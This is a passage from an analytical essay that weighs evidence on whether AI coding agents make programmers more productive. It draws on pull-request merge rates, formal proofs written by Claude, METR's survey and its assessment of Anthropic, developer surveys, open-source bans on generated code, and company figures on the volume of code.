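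The kind of task clearly affects how often projects accept code from AI agents. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 7,000 pull requests by five agents. Projects accepted about 82% of those that changed documentation and 66% of those that added new features. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani and colleagues, 2026) examined a larger set from the same collection. It found that merge rates were highest for documentation and for changes to how projects are built and tested automatically, and lowest for bug fixes and performance improvements.

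This order roughly matches how hard the work is to check. Anyone who knows the program can tell whether a paragraph of documentation is accurate. A bug fix may look right without removing the cause of the bug, and a change meant to improve performance can speed up one case and slow down another. Li and colleagues cite research in which security-related pull requests by agents also had lower merge rates and waited longer for review, as one would expect if reviewers are more careful where mistakes can do more harm.

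The figures for tests and refactoring are harder to interpret. Watanabe and colleagues found that developers took on these jobs, as well as documentation, more often with Claude Code than without it, probably because they expected the agent to handle them well. If developers give agents only the easy refactorings, a high acceptance rate doesn't show that agents can do the hard ones. Comparisons between kinds of task have the same problem, because developers may choose easy documentation jobs but try agents on difficult bugs.

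Researchers also see only some of the agents' work. Agarwal and colleagues had to identify it from traces such as the names of branches (separate lines of work within a project) or a note that Claude Code had generated the change. A developer can remove the note and submit the code as their own. Li and colleagues found that automated accounts submitted less than 0.2% of the merged pull requests in two AI infrastructure projects, vLLM and SGLang. They conclude that people were responsible for the projects' rapid growth, but agents often work through a developer's ordinary account, so the count doesn't separate agents' code from handwritten code.

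A merge is also limited evidence of success. Somebody judged the change good enough at the time, but the review may have taken a long time, and the code may have caused trouble afterwards. Projects that use agents have tended to accumulate more complicated code.

### Code with a machine-checked proof

Checking takes the least effort when a computer can do all of it. In formal verification, someone writes an exact statement about a program and proves it mathematically. Unlike a test, which covers only the inputs somebody tried, the proof covers every input the statement includes. A program called a proof checker rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow from the ones before. A model can write a proof thousands of lines long and nobody has to read it, but people do have to read the statement and decide whether it is the one they need.

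On October 22, 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with its partner Theorem. In some cases, Claude first had to patch bugs it found, because the original code did not have the property to be proved.

One of the 123 libraries is for chips that use RISC-V, an open standard for processor design. Claude proved that single-threaded test programs built from this library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. A single-threaded program carries out one sequence of instructions at a time, and a memory error occurs when a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't. The proofs do not show that the 123 libraries are free of bugs or secure against every attack.

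The proof does not cover larger inputs or programs that run several sequences at once, and it covers only the uses of the library that appear in the test programs. Even with the proof, the library could return a wrong answer every time without crashing. Still, attackers often exploit memory errors, and ruling them out for every input up to the size limit is far stronger than finding none in a million random trials.

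Experts used to need years for such work. Verifying the kernel, or core, of the operating system seL4 took 20 person-years. But the seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification requires, not only that it avoids certain crashes, so we can't use it to estimate how many hours Claude saved. Most of the 123 libraries would probably have had no proof at all otherwise, so the benefit is mostly the value of having the proofs rather than time saved.

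### Which readings this leaves standing

The proofs refute the universal reading, with work much harder than Sanfilippo's chart or Peng and colleagues' toy server. They also contradict Grinberg's premise that checking generated code takes at least as long as writing it. Anthropic and Theorem still had to choose the statements and pay for the computing, but the proof checker did most of the checking that a human reviewer would otherwise have done.

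These results are only weak evidence against the claim that models are worse than useless on average. Most programming tasks don't come with an exact statement of what the program should do, and writing one can be harder than writing the program. A company that wants a better booking page can prove that the page never crashes, but not that customers will understand it. To estimate the average effect from studies of models working alone, we would need to know how much ordinary work resembles the tasks that are easy to check, and neither benchmarks nor GitHub records show that.

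In the studies, current models often succeed at well-defined work that is quick to check. The claim that they are worse than useless on average therefore depends more on users choosing tasks badly or missing faults.

The claim that models are worse than useless holds up best for experts maintaining code they know well. METR's maintainers rejected many patches for breaking conventions that the tests didn't check, and experts in the first trial lost time partly because the models lacked unwritten knowledge of the project. Time horizons are also a poor guide to how much these experts would gain, because the people METR times are mostly skilled programmers who are new to the code. A task that takes such a person a week might take the maintainer a day. If the agent succeeds half the time, it saves the maintainer time only if prompting, waiting and checking take less than 4 hours, compared with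 20 for the newcomer.

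## Surveys, first-hand accounts and company figures

Programmers know how much of their own work resembles the tasks that models do well, and researchers can survey thousands of them cheaply. But programmers can misjudge their own speed, as METR's first trial showed. Company figures on generated code don't depend on such judgements, but they measure the amount of code rather than useful results, and some come from companies that sell the tools.

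### Speed and value in METR's survey

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and doctoral students, and 48 founders and managers. The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed. The median reported gain in value was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how METR phrased the question.

The speed question was how long people's tasks would have taken without AI. The value questions were about how useful their work was as a whole. One was how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. Another was how many copies of themselves working without AI their team would have to hire to replace them.

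The gains in speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks they would not have done by hand, as Sanfilippo did with the Bluetooth program. METR's example is a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that isn't important to the project. Suppose the researcher spends 36 hours of a 40-hour week on ordinary work, without AI, and 4 hours on a dashboard that would have taken 120 hours by hand. The same work would have taken 156 hours without AI, so the speed gain is 156/40, or 3.9 times. If the dashboard is worth as much as 6 hours of ordinary work, the value gain is 42/40, or 1.05 times. If it is worth only 2 hours, the week was less useful than one without AI, although the researcher can still truthfully report being 3.9 times as fast.

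The strong form of the claim is therefore compatible with a large reported speed gain, but not with an accurate report of a value gain. METR also asked respondents to look back to March 2025, when its first trial was under way, and the median answer was a value gain of 1.3 times.

In that trial, developers thought they were 1.25 times as fast with AI but worked at 0.84 times their normal speed, so they overestimated by a factor of about 1.5. If the survey's respondents overestimated as much, the median value gains of 1.4 to 2 times would shrink to between 0.94 and 1.34 times. This correction is only an illustration, because the trial measured time rather than value and involved different people and older tools. But it shows that the lowest of METR's three medians is too close to 1 to rule out a small loss.

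The sample may also be skewed towards people who find the tools useful. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, although its staff and their contacts responded far more often. Half of the respondents regularly used Claude Code, and people who had given up on AI had little reason to fill in a long questionnaire about it. METR paid about 70% of the participants, which may have brought in some who would not otherwise have responded.

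METR examined the seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It was suspicious of two more because their descriptions did not fit what it knew about agents. One person seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR thought "speed" or "quantity" described the gain better than "value". It had too little information to judge the last two. Even if all seven exaggerated, the median of 349 answers would barely change, but more modest answers could be exaggerated too, and they are harder to check against public work.

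METR's own staff reported the smallest value gains of any group. METR leans towards thinking that its staff gave lower, more realistic estimates because they knew about the earlier trial, though they may also have overcorrected or had different work to do.

The median respondent also said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI for that month. This is consistent with a large perceived gain, but METR considers it weak evidence. Nobody had to pay, some people offered more than their whole estimated salary, and Claude Opus 4.6 had guessed the salaries.

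### What the large surveys found

Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) was larger, with 30,903 responses from 169 countries. The company runs a question-and-answer site for programmers and sells data for training AI. Fewer than half of the participants answered the questions about AI. Of those who did, 62% had a favourable attitude to using AI tools at work and about 22% had an unfavourable attitude. The table shows how much 14,304 respondents trusted the tools' output.

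| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when it is easy to verify | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Do not trust it for most tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow adds up the four kinds of trust and reports that 87% of respondents now have some trust in AI, up from 31% a year earlier. Much of that increase probably comes from a change in the question. In 2025 Stack Overflow asked people to rate their trust in the accuracy of the output, from high trust to high distrust. Someone who trusts a model only with low-risk work might have chosen "distrust" on that scale but counts as having some trust in 2026.

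Developers seem to choose tasks for AI by how easily they can check its output. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of those who develop with AI mainly use it to generate code in areas they know and 61% to debug. Only 20% mainly use it to release, run or repair live systems, where a mistake can reach customers at once. The 67% doesn't show that AI helps expert maintainers, because knowing an area is not the same as having maintained a codebase for years.

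Of the respondents who use coding assistants or agents, 73% use them daily. Daily use would be hard to explain if the tools were obviously useless, but it can also be a habit or an employer's rule. Anyone can take part in the survey, and Our World in Data points out that Stack Overflow promotes it mainly through its own website, blog and email list. Developers who now ask a chatbot instead of visiting the site are therefore less likely to see it. Surveys about AI itself may have the opposite bias. beSpacific's *State of Web Dev AI survey* quotes the organisers of one such survey, which had 7,258 participants, as warning that developers who already use and care about AI are probably more likely to respond.

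In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, about two-thirds of respondents said they were frustrated by AI answers that are "almost right, but not quite", and 45% by the extra time it takes to debug generated code. Both problems are real, but the survey did not measure how many hours people lost to them or whether they saved more elsewhere.

Atlassian (2025), which makes Jira, surveyed 3,500 developers and managers in six countries, and 68% reported saving more than 10 hours a week with AI. A year later, the share reporting savings of 10 hours or more was 26%, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). Only 28% noticed clearly less friction in their work than before AI, and engineering leaders reported spending more time than developers did managing and correcting AI output.

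The models improved during that year, so the fall is surprising. Respondents may have become more realistic, or may no longer remember how long the work took by hand. Some of the time saved on coding may also have gone into reviewing more changes. Atlassian sells software for coordinating teams and benefits if customers conclude that faster coding is not enough, but it had the same interest in 2025, when its figures were much more positive.

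These figures are also far below those in METR's survey. Someone who saves 10 hours in a 40-hour week does 50 hours' worth of work, so they are 1.25 times as fast. To be three times as fast, they would have to save 80 hours a week. Only a quarter of Atlassian's respondents reached 10 hours, so most reported savings that imply they were less than 1.25 times as fast. The two surveys asked different people different questions, but the gap is so wide that it would be unwise to rely on either number.

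*Beyond the Commit* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) found even smaller savings in a survey about GitHub Copilot, answered by 2,989 engineers at one bank, BNY Mellon. Three of the five researchers work there. Although 86% of the engineers were satisfied with the tool, about 60% reported saving less than an hour a week, or under 2.5% of a 40-hour week. Nearly 400 were very satisfied despite saving about half an hour or less, while more than 100 saved over two hours but were neutral or dissatisfied. The correlation between satisfaction and time saved was 0.34, so one explains about 12% of the variation in the other.

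The bank's questionnaire could not have detected net harm. Its options ran from "No time savings" to "2+ hours per week", so engineers who lost time had no way to report it. Some of those who chose the lowest option may have been slower with Copilot.

### What programmers report about particular tasks

Individual accounts can't show how common an experience is, but they describe the work in more detail. In 2026, 404 Media's *Software Developers Say AI Is Rotting Their Brains* reported on developers whose employers require them to use AI. Many of those posting on forums such as Reddit and Hacker News said that reviewing the output and fixing its mistakes made the job slower, harder and more frustrating. Some also felt they were losing their skills.

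A designer at a medium-sized technology company described being ordered to use agents to make broad changes across the codebase. The designer said hundreds of colleagues were doing the same, with "no way to evaluate" whether so much code was secure or well written. This is close to the worst case for the tools, because the changes are large, nobody can check them properly, and the employer rather than the programmer decides when to use AI. The designer's prediction of a tangle of technical debt is plausible for that company, but it is still only a prediction. The account may also not be typical, since 404 Media sought out people who were under pressure to use AI.

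Engineers at BNY Mellon gave more favourable accounts of other tasks. One engineer, who was upgrading projects that depended on 30 to 40 libraries, no longer needed to look up answers on Stack Overflow. Another, who worked in both Java and Python, had less documentation to read. In these tasks, the engineer knows what the result should be and lacks only details that the model can supply. But a colleague commenting on the survey reported that when Copilot made a mistake, asking for a fix "just returns the same wrong answer".

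Some experienced programmers have changed their minds in favour of the tools. In mid-2025 Sanfilippo, the creator of Redis, still advised programmers to stay closely involved and not to leave the coding to agents. In January 2026, in a post titled *Don't fall into the anti-AI hype*, he said that writing the code oneself no longer makes sense for most projects, except for fun. Claude Code had added support for international characters to a text-editing library of his and fixed intermittent failures in Redis's tests. It had also taken five minutes to write a 700-line C program that runs a small language model.

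Sanfilippo gave Claude Code the design document for a change he had already made to Redis's internals, and it reproduced weeks of his work in about 20 minutes. Few people know a codebase as well as he knows Redis, so this is a counterexample to the idea that the tools always slow experts down on their own code. But the saving looks larger than it would normally be, because he had already worked out the design and, having written the change himself, could check the new version unusually easily.

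Mitchell Hashimoto, who develops the terminal program Ghostty, reported in early 2026 that he came to value agents only after deliberately doing his work twice, first by hand and then with an agent that could not see his solution. Duplicating the work was unpleasant and made him less productive at the time, but he learned which tasks to give to an agent and which to do himself. A short study of someone at that stage would record a loss in productivity, though a study of Hashimoto a year later might record a gain.

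### Projects that refuse generated code

Open-source projects other than Asahi Linux have also refused generated code. They give reasons ranging from copyright to the burden on reviewers.

In May 2024, the NetBSD operating system project adopted rules that presumed generated code to be "tainted", meaning that its licence might not be compatible with the project's, and required written approval before anyone committed it. The project behind QEMU, a program that imitates one computer on another, began declining generated code in June 2025 for a similar legal reason. Its contributors must certify that they have the right to submit their code, and the project doubted that anyone could do so for a model's output. Contributors could still use AI for research and debugging if none of the output ended up in the contribution. Both policies rest on legal concerns, so neither is evidence for the strong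 form of the claim.

In April 2024 Gentoo, a version of Linux maintained by volunteers, banned contributions made with AI tools, citing copyright, ethics and quality. On quality, its council argued that models produce plausible but meaningless content, and that reviewers would have to do an unfair amount of work to find the mistakes. The council granted that the tools could help careful users, but said it could not rely on contributors being careful. It based these arguments on its judgement of the chatbots and assistants of early 2024 rather than on measurements.

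A ban for that reason can be sensible even if the tools help most people who use them. Suppose that a maintainer takes half an hour to review a generated contribution, and that an acceptable one saves the project three hours of work. The project gains only if more than one contribution in six is acceptable. If only one in ten is, maintainers spend five hours on review for every three hours saved, although each contributor may have spent only minutes. The same is true of careless contributions written by hand, but those take more effort to produce, which keeps their number down. Such a ban is therefore evidence that generated contributions burden reviewers, not that a model harms programmers who use it on their own code and check the results.

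### Code volume at Anthropic

Technology companies often announce how much of their code AI writes. According to 404 Media, Google put the share at three-quarters of its new code in April 2026. Anthropic said in an October securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. It also said that the amount of code contributed per engineer per day in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

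The first kind of figure shows only how much of the code AI wrote. A company could reach 90% by ordering its engineers to use AI for everything, even if each change then took longer. The second kind shows that AI tools greatly increase the amount of code, but not that the extra code is useful. Some of it may be tests and internal tools that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. These may be worth having without making an engineer's work 45 times as valuable.

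Anthropic acknowledged the problem when it published an earlier figure in *When AI builds itself*. It reported that its engineers contributed eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, and called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. If the two figures measure roughly the same thing, code per engineer rose more than fivefold in a single quarter. Engineers are very unlikely to have become five times as useful in that time. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic's June figures were unaudited and appeared days after the company filed to go public.

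Kwa's formula gives a rough estimate of how such volumes could affect total output. If coding takes 30% of the job and code can replace other work moderately well (σ close to 1), eight times as much code implies 1.9 times as much output, and 45 times as much implies 3.1 times. If the generated code is also 2.57 times as long as handwritten code for the same task, the results fall to 1.4 and 2.4 times. Kwa concluded from the eightfold increase that each researcher's output had more than doubled. In this version of the formula, that requires coding to take at least a third of the time. These figures cannot refute the strong form, because the formula assumes that the extra code is useful and creates no extra work for anyone else.

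Anthropic's estimate of the benefit is much lower than its code figures. In its August 2026 risk report, summarised by Benzinga (2026), the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an unpublished version of the report in which the central estimate was just under a twofold speedup, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low.

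Surveys of Anthropic's staff have suggested larger gains, but the surveys have some serious weaknesses. METR (2026) criticised the sample size, framing and lack of detail in the questions of one survey, which the company cited in a risk report in February. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers what a later claim of a fourfold gain would have to mean. On one straightforward reading, AI would have to be as useful to Anthropic as giving every technical employee four hours for each hour worked, including time spent in meetings and thinking as well as coding. The post calls a gain that large very unlikely.

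### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff examined Anthropic's progress more directly between August 12 and October 29, 2026, by interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR relies on donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

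METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is very uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. The main calculation used an index of benchmark scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

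METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. The last column of the table applies the 80% figure to METR's different estimates. For example, if the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and 20% of that increase had other causes, the pace without AI's contribution would have been 1.18, so AI multiplied the pace by about 1.6 (1.9 / 1.18).

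| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period | Part of the speedup due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest, across different ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |
| Including models from other companies | 1.4 times | 1.3 times |
| Main estimate | 1.9 times | 1.6 times |
| Highest, across different ways of analysing the benchmarks | 2.9 times | 2.1 times |

Every row in the table shows a gain, and the main estimate is close to Anthropic's own. All the gains are tiny compared with a 45-fold increase in code. The comparison period already included some use of AI, so the table shows how much more AI helped than before. At the low end, part of the gain could come from the tools no longer slowing people down, which they did in METR's first trial. The main estimate is too high for that to be a likely explanation.

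Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping competitors. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the unpublished evidence is stronger than the benchmarks. That may be right, but METR also says that much of the hidden evidence could be interpreted in several ways. METR is a more credible judge than Anthropic, since it reached its own conclusions and had earlier published the best evidence that AI slows developers down.

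The assessment is good evidence against the strong form of the claim at Anthropic, where AI appears to speed up the whole process of building models, not just the typing of code. It is weaker evidence about other workplaces. Anthropic's staff can use models before the public can, and they don't pay retail prices. They can also test many of their changes against benchmarks, whereas someone maintaining a bank's old payment system has no comparable score for judging whether a change helped.
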